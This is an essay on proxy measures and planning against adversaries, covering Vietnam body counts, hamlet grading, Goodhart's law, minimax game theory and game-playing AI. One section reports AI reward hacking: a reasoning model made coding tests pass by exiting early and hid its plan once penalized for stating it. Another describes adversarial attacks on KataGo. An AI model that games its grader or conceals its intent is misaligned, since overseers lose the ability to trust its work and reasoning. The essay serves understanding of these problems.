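The enemy attacked first in 37 of the 56 fights, or 66 per cent, and had the advantage of surprise in another seven. A separate Army study of fights in late 1965 and early 1966 found that the enemy started 88 per cent of them.

The sample of 56 was small and wasn't random. It came from narratives by the military writers S.L.A. Marshall and F.J. West, who may well have preferred dramatic fights. But the analysts also went through official reports on 77 American operations. Of the enemy casualties they could classify by whether the enemy had sought the fight, 62 per cent came from fights it had sought. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the reports gave the circumstances of only 38 per cent of all the casualties they listed. Even among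 the classified casualties, more than a third came from fights the enemy hadn't sought.

In a draft memo of May 1, 1967, Enthoven worked out what this meant for Westmoreland's request for up to 200,000 more troops. On the most optimistic assumptions, the extra troops would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, some 400 more than the enemy could replace. Enthoven thought it would then take ten years to wipe the enemy out. At 400 a week, it would take nearly fourteen years to eliminate the 285,000 enemy soldiers in Westmoreland's figures.

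The optimistic case assumed that enemy losses would rise in proportion to American strength. In 1966, American forces grew by 23 per cent between the first and last quarters, but enemy losses grew by only 13 per cent. The optimistic case also assumed that the unusually good kill ratio of early 1967 would last. At the average ratio for 1966, the enemy would lose about 2,100 soldiers a week, less than two-thirds of the number it could replace.

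The underlying problem is easier to see if *L* has two parts. Let *C* be the enemy's losses in fights it chose and *F* its losses in fights that American forces made it have:

L = C + F

The enemy can bring *C* close to zero by lying low, so it can stay below the crossover point as long as *F* is smaller than *R*. By Enthoven's figures, *R* was about 3,300 a week, and he believed the enemy could probably hold its total losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the Americans sent. If so, *F* was at most about 2,000, and the enemy would pass the crossover point only in weeks when it chose to attack a lot.

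Even accurate body counts couldn't have shown whether the enemy was able to avoid its losses. Suppose inspectors had checked every body in March 1967 and confirmed that enemy losses exceeded replacements, which was the crossover point. The enemy could still have reduced its losses in April by fighting less. Reaching the crossover point would have shown only that the enemy was willing to lose that many soldiers in March.

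Enthoven also suspected that Hanoi would keep its losses low enough to bear indefinitely but high enough to tempt the Americans into sending more troops, until the American public turned against the war. If so, Hanoi was deliberately exploiting the American use of the body count. The memo contains no evidence from Hanoi for this, and Hanoi could have benefited from the measure without ever considering it.

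### The Army's reply

In September 1968 the office published a statistical test in its monthly report. The analysts reasoned that deaths should rise and fall with American operations if those operations decided how many soldiers died, and with enemy attacks if the enemy decided. They compared monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968 and found that enemy attacks accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 per cent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relationship to either, while the number of days that allied battalions spent on operations accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths. In II Corps, one of the country's four military regions, the pattern was much weaker, and neither side seemed to be in control.

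The Army Staff replied the next month that the test was fallacious. An enemy attack is a fight by definition, but an allied operation counted as one whether it involved a dozen fights or none, so attacks were bound to track deaths more closely than operations were. The Army also argued that a force that uses its initiative mainly to avoid battle isn't dominating anything, and that the enemy's decisions to attack weren't entirely voluntary.

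The statistical objection is strong. The data also include the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked cities across South Vietnam. Attacks and deaths on both sides jumped together, and a few months like that can produce a high correlation almost on their own. The analysts called the result tentative.

The Army's point about dominating the battlefield is less convincing. An enemy who can avoid battle can defeat a strategy of attrition without dominating the battlefield, just by keeping *L* below *R* until the other side withdraws. The analysts replied along these lines.

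The Tet Offensive is a better objection to Enthoven's argument than any the Army raised. The enemy could control its losses, and in 1968 it chose to take enormous ones. Jones writes that the offensive eviscerated the Viet Cong. Attrition can therefore benefit from an opponent's decision to attack, even if it can't force that decision. But Enthoven's office estimated later that year that the enemy had enough manpower to last at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968. The article in War on the Rocks concludes that Westmoreland's worst error was vastly underestimating both the losses the enemy would accept and its control over them, and that the body count itself was not the main problem.

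### Grading the hamlets

Besides killing enemy soldiers, the Americans wanted the South Vietnamese government to control the countryside, and they needed a proxy for that too. In 1967 they launched the Hamlet Evaluation System, which was highly controversial even at the time. *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022) describes it as a population database combined with monthly surveys.

American advisers graded the hamlets in their districts from A to E on 18 indicators. Half covered security, including Viet Cong activity and the strength of local defences, and half covered development, including schools and local government. Hamlets under Viet Cong control got a V. Officials in Saigon and Washington could add up the people living in A, B and C hamlets and report what share of the population was relatively secure.

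A hamlet with good defences and no school might get the same overall grade as one with a school and poor defences. None of the indicators directly measured whether villagers supported the government. Advisers also graded the districts they were supposed to improve, which gave them some of the same incentives that colonels had with body counts.

The Pentagon tried to fix part of this problem by revising the Hamlet Evaluation System. The revised version's files begin in 1969, according to the US National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System Files*. Advisers now answered set questions, and a computer assigned the grades. They could still give flattering answers, but it was harder to raise a hamlet's grade to a B on a general impression.

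Later researchers found useful information in the grades. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used the system's data to study killings of civilians and found that they depended on how much control each side had over an area, as existing theories of civil war predicted. Random or invented grades would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The result could be partly circular, since advisers considered Viet Cong activity when they graded a hamlet. Still, it suggests that the grades tracked territorial control reasonably well, even if they measured loyalty poorly.

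This is one reason the system still has defenders. After 13 years of war in Afghanistan, a contributor to Small Wars Journal argued that commanders there were misjudging their campaign and should adopt a similar system. But Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) presents a RAND study in which Ben Connable blames an overreliance on aggregated numbers for many of the problems in judging such campaigns. These views are compatible, because the researchers who studied the killings compared places with each other, while a national percentage leaves out most of what the advisers knew about each place.

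The body count was still useful to people who knew its flaws. Enthoven's analysts used inflated casualty reports to show that 62 per cent of the classifiable losses came from fights the enemy had sought. Inflation was unlikely to change that share much, because it would stay the same if every unit doubled its figures, and nobody's promotion depended on it.

### AI systems that game their scores

Developers train an AI model by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to raise the scores. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so Goodhart's law applies to it.

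For chatbots, the score often comes from a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answers people would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested what happens when a language model is heavily optimized for such a score. The researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained weaker proxy models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model to score well on the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

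The paper gives a clear example of the causal variant. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper leaves out the adversarial variant, in which a model manipulates its score, because models in 2022 weren't capable enough to do this. It warns that its results might not hold once models were capable enough.

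In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that learned to cheat while training on programming tasks. The model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests, but it sometimes made the program exit early in a way that the grader recorded as a pass. It had often written out its plan to cheat in its reasoning, so the researchers tried penalizing it for writing such plans. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

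In both the military and the AI case, someone rewarded a number, and behaviour that produced the number became more common whether or not it did any good. But developers have some advantages over generals, because they can rerun the training with better tests, read thousands of attempts and check whether a program works. Checking whether a campaign plan was good is much harder. An AI advisor trained on officers' ratings could become very good at writing plans that officers like, and they might not find out whether the plans work until they fight a war.

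Testing before use may not catch the problem, because tests on past data can't show how the environment will react. An advisor that accurately predicts enemy losses from last year's battles has learned how the enemy behaved before anyone followed the advisor's plans. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the strong form of the law could apply to almost any algorithm that changes the environment it works in, whether or not it uses machine learning.

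### What auditing and extra measures can fix

Planners can do quite a lot about the regressional, extremal and causal variants. For the regressional variant, they can add measures with independent errors, which makes it less likely that luck decides the top score. For the extremal variant, they can treat forecasts outside the range of past experience with suspicion, or push a measure less hard once it leaves that range. Experiments help with the causal variant. For example, headquarters can order extra night patrols in randomly chosen districts and compare these with the other districts to see whether the patrols protect villages.

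Auditing also works against gaming by people on one's own side. Inspectors can make surprise recounts and compare reported deaths with captured weapons, and the Army can stop basing promotions on the body count. Developers can similarly give an AI model tests it hasn't seen and prevent it from tampering with the grader. These checks have to improve as the model does, and OpenAI found that penalizing visible cheating can teach a model to hide it. It is unclear whether developers can stay ahead, but they control the training and can inspect the model's internals, so this may be a practical limit.

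The enemy is different because an inspector can't order it to fight. Adding measures helps only if the enemy can't manipulate them all, or if doing so means giving up something it cares about. In Vietnam, a better test would have compared enemy replacements with *F*, the losses that American forces could impose against the enemy's will, excluding losses in fights the enemy chose. The enemy could have lowered *F* too, by hiding better or pulling back from the villages, but pulling back would have given the Americans part of what they wanted. A planner can look for measures like this, which an opponent can spoil only by making concessions. Such a measure may not exist, and without one the adversarial variant remains, however good the data are.

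Vietnam is weaker evidence for a hard limit than this may suggest, though. In an October 1965 briefing, General William DePuy said that the more often search-and-destroy operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight. According to a May 1967 memo from Enthoven's office, Westmoreland's headquarters had admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse battle, but had never accounted for this when calculating how many troops it needed. An AI advisor could have classified far more than 56 fights and presented the results alongside the troop request. That could have shown much earlier that the enemy largely controlled the number the strategy depended on, although it wouldn't have made attrition work.

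## What the best plan means against an opponent who responds

The enemy in Vietnam could largely choose when to fight, so its losses were very hard to predict. In some conflicts, planners can do without such predictions by finding a plan that keeps their own expected losses below a known level whatever the enemy does, even if the enemy has read the plan. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows when such plans exist and how to find them.

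### Planning against nature and against people

Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, compared military planning with building a telephone network or an express railway. Railway engineers mostly have to overcome natural obstacles, such as storms, earthquakes and difficult terrain, while military planners have to expect obstacles that other people create on purpose.

Optimizing means something different when an opponent can respond. An engineer designing a bridge can estimate how often the river floods to each height and choose the design that does best on average, because the bridge won't make the river flood more often. An enemy who sees where the defences are can attack somewhere else, so the planner's choice changes the odds it was based on.

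Wohlstetter wrote that studies like the one on air bases had made "little or no use of game theory". The analysts instead estimated how long each measure would keep working. In the early 1950s they designed a bomber force that relied on warning of an attack, and they expected faster weapons to make warning inadequate by the early 1960s. Their 1954 study proposed hardened shelters, and they expected more accurate missiles to defeat the shelters by the end of the 1960s. By Wohlstetter's own account, both estimates held up well.

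This approach suits a threat like a new missile, which takes about ten years to go from a proven principle to a working force, but an attacker who only has to pick a different target can respond overnight.

### A defender with two sites

Suppose a defender has a large fuel depot worth 2 and a small one worth 1, but only enough missiles to guard one. An attacker strikes one depot and destroys it only if it is unguarded. The table gives the defender's losses.

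| | Attacker hits the large depot | Attacker hits the small depot |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the large depot | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards the small depot | 2 | 0 |

If the danger were lightning, the defender could treat this as an ordinary optimization problem. Suppose the defender has one lightning rod, and lightning strikes both depots equally often. The average loss per strike is 1/2 with the rod on the large depot and 1 with the rod on the small one, so the defender should put the rod on the large depot and leave it there.

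An attacker can look for the missiles before choosing a target. The best reply to a strategy is the move that does best against it. If the defender always guards the large depot, the attacker's best reply is to hit the small one, and the defender loses 1. If the defender always guards the small depot, the attacker's best reply is to hit the large one, and the defender loses 2. The max-min plan is the one with the best worst-case result across all the opponent's replies. Of these two plans, guarding the large depot is the max-min plan.

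The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of guarding the large depot. The expected losses are:

- 2(1 − *p*) if the attacker hits the large depot
- *p* if the attacker hits the small depot

Raising *p* lowers the first number and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = 2/3. The expected loss is then 2/3 whatever the attacker does, a third less than with the best fixed plan. This holds even if the attacker knows *p*, as long as the defender keeps each night's random choice secret.

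The attacker can make a similar calculation. Hitting the large depot with probability *q* does expected damage of 1 − *q* if the defender is guarding the large depot and 2*q* if the defender is guarding the small one. Both equal 2/3 when *q* = 1/3. So the attacker can guarantee expected damage of at least 2/3, and the defender can keep it to at most 2/3. The attacker should usually hit the less valuable depot because the defender's missiles are usually at the other one.

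John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees always meet like this under certain conditions. There must be exactly two players, one must gain exactly what the other loses, and each must have a finite list of options that both sides know. If *E*(*x*, *y*) is one player's expected result from using mixed strategy *x* against *y*, the minimax theorem states:

max over *x* of (min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*)) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*))

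The left side is the most the player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest level the opponent can hold the player to. Their common value is called the value of the game. A pair of strategies that achieves this value is an equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Hitch's worry about predicting the enemy doesn't matter here, because the defender's guarantee requires no forecast at all.

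Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows a strategy can gain by playing the best reply to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) measures this gain relative to the value of the game, which is 2/3 in this example.

| Defender's strategy | Attacker's best reply | Expected loss | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the large depot | Hit the small one | 1 | 1/3 |
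| Always guard the small depot | Hit the large one | 2 | 4/3 |
| Toss a fair coin | Hit the large one | 1 | 1/3 |
| Guard the large depot with probability 2/3 | Either | 2/3 | 0 |

The coin toss is no better than always guarding the large depot, so being unpredictable isn't enough. The probabilities also have to be right.

The guarantee covers only the average loss. On any one night the defender loses 0, 1 or 2, and a commander who loses the large depot because of a random choice may struggle to justify that choice to an inquiry. If losing that depot would lose the war, a value of 2 is too low. With a large depot worth *v* and a small one worth 1, the defender should guard the large one with probability *v*/(*v* + 1), which is 90 per cent if *v* is 9.

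### Guessing the attacker's habits

The defender could also try to predict the attacker. Suppose the attacker has hit the large depot in six of the last twelve raids. If this even split continues, always guarding the large depot will lose 1/2 per raid, which is 1/6 less than the mixed strategy loses. But if the attacker notices and switches to the small depot, the loss rises to 1, which is 1/3 more than the mixed strategy loses.

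The defender therefore risks twice as much as it could gain. The guess is worth making only if the attacker is more than two-thirds likely to keep the habit. A more cautious defender could guard the large depot 80 per cent of the time, losing 0.6 on average if the habit lasts and 0.8 at worst. This reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss, but the loss is still twice the gain.

The attacker might also have no habit. An attacker who follows the equilibrium and hits the large depot with probability 1/3 on each raid will still hit it six or more times in twelve raids about 18 per cent of the time.

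However, the mixed strategy loses 2/3 per raid even against an attacker who always hits the large depot, while a defender who noticed this habit could lose nothing. The mixed strategy gains only from worse mistakes, like bombing an empty field. A sensible compromise might be to exploit a clear habit while it lasts and return to the mixed strategy once the attacker changes. The defender would then be exposed only in the raids before noticing the change. The number of those raids and the damage from each matter much more in a war than in a card game.

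### When the guarantee is worth less

A planner can work out a max-min plan even when the theorem's conditions don't hold. The plan still limits losses if the planner has listed every option and valued the losses correctly, but it may be much too cautious.

Suppose the attacker wants the small depot more because it supplies a unit that the attacker plans to fight next. To the attacker, the small depot is worth 2 and the large one 1. A defender who knows this can guard the small depot 65 per cent of the time and let the attacker learn those odds. Hitting the small depot then gains the attacker 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 on average, and hitting the large one gains 0.65. So the attacker attacks the small depot, and the defender's expected loss is 0.35, about half the guaranteed 2/3.

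If the defender is wrong about the attacker's aims, and the attacker values the depots as the defender does, the attacker will hit the large one. The expected loss is then 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, about twice the guaranteed 2/3. A planner who doesn't know the opponent's aims can accept the guaranteed 2/3 or gamble on a guess about them.

Mesic and Hamilton (2004), in a RAND brief on attacks against air defences and missile launchers, say that knowing the opponent's real objectives is a great advantage. They treat such fights as two-player games in which the enemy also decides whether to fight. An enemy's decision not to launch its missiles is already a worthwhile result for the attacker. In Vietnam, the enemy undermined a strategy of attrition by avoiding combat, but a missile crew that hides and never fires does not help its own side.

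The guarantee is also less useful when the two sides share some interests. Two nuclear powers in a crisis both want to avoid a war. A max-min planner ignores this and prepares for the enemy action that would hurt its own side most, even if that action would ruin the enemy too. If the worst thing the enemy can do is strike first, the plan with the best worst case may be to strike before the enemy does, although both sides would prefer peace.

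Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the outcome of bargaining depends on what each side expects the other to accept, and that this expectation depends in turn on what each side thinks the other expects. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place would have worked as well if both had picked it, so no calculation from the options and preferences could have produced that answer without some knowledge of how people think about New York.

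Schelling also pointed out that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, which makes its threat to stay and fight more believable. Giving up options can help when the sides share an interest in avoiding a battle, or merely want different things, but it never helps when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the example with different aims, the defender did better by committing to a 65 per cent guard and letting the attacker see it.

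With three or more players, a guarantee has to hold even if all the others act together. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A player who plans for an alliance of the other six can guarantee almost nothing. In practice, the outcome depends on who allies with whom, which the minimax theorem does not predict.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium. But a game may have many, and a player may do much better in some than in others. If two players each follow a different equilibrium, both can do badly, as when two drivers meet on a narrow road and swerve towards each other. This problem doesn't arise under the conditions of the minimax theorem, where all of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantee the same minimum payoff.

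### How hard equilibria are to compute

When two players have opposed interests, a standard method called linear programming finds the equilibrium fairly quickly once someone has written out the options. But an option in a real game is a complete plan for every situation that might come up, and the number of such plans can be astronomical. Hidden information makes this worse. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, compare Texas hold'em poker, where an opponent can hold 1,326 different hands, with the board game Stratego, where the pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways.

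Games with partly shared interests are harder still. In 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng completed a proof that finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game is as hard as any problem in a large class called PPAD. Many people had looked for a fast method for that class, but nobody had found one. The proof may come close to setting a firm limit for the worst cases, but real conflicts might not be among them, and a planner could often settle for an approximate answer. Even a planner with a complete list of equilibria would still face Schelling's problem of working out which one the opponent expects.

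### AI in games with fixed rules

AI has largely overcome the problem of size in games with opposed interests and fixed rules. In 2015, a University of Alberta team led by Michael Bowling computed a nearly unexploitable strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A perfect opponent who knew the strategy would win, on average, less than a thousandth of the big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand. Few other results on games this large give an upper limit on exploitability rather than a record of wins.

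Other systems have shown their strength by beating people. In 2017 the program Libratus defeated champions at two-player poker without fixed bet sizes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus's aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot) weren't part of top-level play at the time. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II, a computer war game in which players can't see most of the map. It trained against a league of other programs, some of which were used only to find its weaknesses.

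Progress took longer in Stratego, which resembles chess with hidden pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, a program that learned an approximate equilibrium by playing against itself. DeepNash ranked third among human players on the game site Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

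Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It cost a few thousand dollars to train, while earlier efforts had cost millions. Ataraxos also learned by playing itself. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns this way can keep switching from rock to paper to scissors and back. The researchers damped these cycles by matching the size of each learning step to the strength of a mathematical restraint on the strategy, and reduced both as training went on. During a game, a separate network generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out its possible moves against them.

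The match was also a modest test of exploitability. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to his play, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win.

In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program to play the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, using no human games. Its style of play was poorly suited to playing with programs trained on human games, which suggests that Diplomacy has several equilibria and that self-play doesn't lead a program to the one people use. This is a version of Schelling's point that researchers can test by computer. The company's later program, Cicero, instead learned from human games and negotiated in English. In 2022 it played well but not at a superhuman level, finishing in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game in an online league.

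Generals.io, an online game, may be the closest game to a military campaign. Each side starts from a base, called its general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the other's general. Armies grow with the territory they hold. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, and both move at once, every half second. A scoreboard shows each side's total army and land, so a player can know that the enemy has a large army but not where it is. Feints and attacks from behind are common.

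In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. The program began with random play and learned only from whether it won or lost. Over two months in the game's public rankings, it came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18.

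Straka and colleagues found that part of the program's network seemed to track where the enemy general might be, even before the general came into view. They divided the map into 64 patches and looked at turns when the armies had met but the general was still hidden. The network's attention peaked on the right patch or one next to it 79 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a random guess.

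The program used the same fixed network throughout, so people had plenty of time to study and adapt to it. The best player beat it 67 times, but 256 games weren't enough to find a reliable way to win. So an opponent who adapts, bluffs and hides isn't a hard limit on planning as long as both sides keep to known rules. These systems do have an accurate simulator, which no military staff has. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 real games in theirs, and it matched the live game on every cell of every turn.

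### Programs that beat superhuman Go players

Even a program that beats every human can have a weakness that is easy to exploit. The best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Go has no hidden information, and programs have played it far better than people for years.

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, by training another program only to beat it. The attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo from random beginnings and learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training started against weak early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker began to win. The researchers could feed any position into KataGo's network but didn't use its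 internal settings.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers fixed this flaw by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching more helped KataGo, but not enough. The table gives results for the version without the fix, with search measured as roughly the number of positions KataGo examined before each move.

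| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training this attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The attacker was terrible at ordinary Go, and amateurs beat it easily, but it beat KataGo, which beats every professional. A single ranking from weak to strong can't describe these results, so KataGo's high rating gave no sign of the weakness.

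People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attacker lost all 50 test games against the retrained KataGo, even with KataGo set to look only slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version of KataGo set to examine 4,096 positions per move.

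In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training KataGo against an attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. The second was a new Go program built on a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, in case KataGo's older type of network had caused the problem. They trained new attackers against each defence.

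| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

All the attackers in the table used some version of the ring. Another attacker exploited an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 version by inducing it to give away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, after training with 6 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

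The defences helped. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI, the 65 per cent in the table fell to 27 per cent when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each defence was very effective against attacks KataGo had already met, and in the nine rounds, finding each attack took about 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist it. But the next attacker usually found a slightly different ring, which a human would have handled just as easily.

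Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method. A program that practises against itself meets only opponents with its own blind spots. They suggest training against a wider range of attackers, using methods like DeepNash's, or updating the program while opponents are trying to exploit it. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two types of network in one program. Tseng and colleagues describe that program as more robust than a similar one with the older type of network, but still vulnerable.

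KataGo released a transformer version in summer 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that its analysis is significantly stronger. Greater strength is a poor reason to expect fewer exploitable weaknesses, because the earlier versions were also strong and still had them. But the attacks by Wang and Tseng were on those earlier versions, so their win rates don't apply to the new one.

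In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone head start against KataGo and won the match two games to one, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports. Most people in the Go world had expected him to lose, even though KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. So the best human needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo when playing normally, while Pelrine had beaten an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone head start.

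### Strength and exploitability

KataGo's weakness isn't a hard limit, and better training may well remove it. Go has a finite number of positions and no hidden information, so a perfect strategy exists, and even beginners can learn to avoid the ring. But the results are a strong reason not to assume that a program that keeps winning is safe from exploitation. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited these flaws before someone trained a program to look for them.

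This limits what we can conclude from the other games. Straka and colleagues report no attempt to train an attacker against their Generals.io program, so its exploitability is unknown. Its 256 games against one excellent player are a much weaker test than KataGo's years of public use. In 2017, Bowling and Viliam Lisý tested several of the strongest poker programs from recent competitions. A simple search for good replies beat these programs by more than three big blinds per hand, about four times what they would have lost by folding every hand.

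There are also reasons to expect the newer programs to be harder to exploit. The methods behind Ataraxos aim at an equilibrium in games with hidden information, so they have to deal with bluffing and with cycles between strategies. KataGo was trained only to win against itself. A trained attacker could help settle whether this difference makes the newer programs much harder to exploit, since every successful attack sets a minimum for a program's exploitability. A failed attack proves much less, because a better attacker might still succeed.

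An enemy's access to an AI advisor matters a great deal. Training the ring attacker took a very large number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. An enemy who meets an American planning system only in battle will get far fewer tries, and the Americans can change the system after a defeat. However, some of the Pentagon's models are versions of commercial products that anyone can practise against. In Go, the attacking program won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against two other strong programs that it hadn't trained on. But once people understood the trick, they beat several such programs consistently. Keeping the military version secret might therefore give little protection if it shares a blind spot with the public version and the enemy understands it.

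The Pentagon could look for such blind spots first by paying a team to train attackers against a copy of its advisor. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less demanding method, MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly and does not require training an attacker. Both methods need a simulation in which to play out the attacks, and they will find only weaknesses that can occur in it.

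## Opponents who act outside the planner's model

The defender with two fuel depots could keep the expected loss to 2/3 per raid by guarding the large depot two-thirds of the time. If the attacker sends enough aircraft to hit both depots on the same night, the missiles save the depot they are guarding and the defender loses the other. The expected loss is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, twice the guaranteed figure. If the attacker bombs the missiles first and then both depots, the defender loses 3. The original calculation was correct, but it covered only attacks on a single depot.

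### What a guarantee covers

An opponent's move is inside the planner's model if the planner has listed it and worked out its effect. Such a move can still be a surprise. A defender may not expect a raid on the small depot on a given night, even though the mixed strategy already accounts for one. A move is outside the model if the planner never listed it, so the calculation contains no result for it.

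Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the planner's result when plan *x* meets enemy move *y*, and let *Y* be the list of enemy moves in the model. The plan's guarantee is the minimum of *u*(*x*, *y*) over *Y*. The real enemy chooses from a longer list, *Z*, which contains everything in *Y* and some other moves. Therefore:

min over *Z* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ min over *Y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

If the opponent has moves the planner didn't list, the plan's guaranteed result can only stay the same or fall. The planner's calculation doesn't show how far it could fall, because it used no information about the missing moves, and searching the listed moves more thoroughly doesn't help.

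The same reasoning works in the planner's favour when the planner gains new options. Adding a plan to the planner's list can raise the best available guarantee but can't lower it.

### Kahn and Mann's air defence

Kahn and Mann worked through an example for a class of Air Force officers. A country has $150 million to protect the bombers on its airfields. It can buy area defences, which attackers meet first, local defences close to the airfields, and shelters for the aircraft. The criterion is the share of the bomber force that survives an attack. Kahn and Mann made up the curves for what each dollar buys ("We just drew them"), so the numbers are only illustrative.

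Intelligence expects eight escorts and eight bombers, carrying eight bombs in total. The enemy can fly the raid in two ways, and the analysts assume it will pick the more damaging one, so they look for a max-min plan, the one with the best worst-case result. They hold one kind of defence fixed, find the best split of the remaining money, then hold another fixed and repeat.

| Step | Area defences ($m) | Local defences ($m) | Shelters ($m) |
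|---|---|---|---|
| Fix local defences at 75 | 23 | 75 | 52 |
| Fix area defences at 23 | 23 | 46 | 81 |
| Fix local defences at 46 | 47 | 46 | 57 |
| Fix area defences at 47 | 47 | 40 | 63 |
| Approximate end of the search | 50 | 40 | 60 |

The first step saves about 55 per cent of the force, and the best possible split saves 59.3 per cent. Many different splits save at least 57 per cent, so it hardly matters if the planners are off by a few million dollars. Kahn and Mann wanted a flat optimum like this one and had little interest in a high, narrow peak that a small error could miss.

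They then asked what would happen if intelligence misjudged the size of the attack. They tried a small attack (12 planes, 8 bombs), a medium one (16 planes, 14 bombs) and a large one (24 planes, 16 bombs). The table shows the share of the force that survives.

| Plan (area / local / shelters, $m) | Small attack | Medium attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for small (72 / 25 / 53) | 69.5% | 39.1% | 15.8% |
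| Best for medium (50 / 40 / 60) | 68.1% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Best for large (0 / 0 / 150) | 51.3% | 31.1% | 26.4% |
| Compromise (30 / 30 / 90) | 66.2% | 38.2% | 23.6% |

To find the compromise, they marked every split that did at least 95 per cent as well as the best one against each attack. The areas for the small and medium attacks overlapped, but the area for the large attack was separate from both. They lowered the standard for the large attack to 90 per cent and chose a split that fell in all three areas. They admitted that relaxing the standard only for the large attack was a judgment call.

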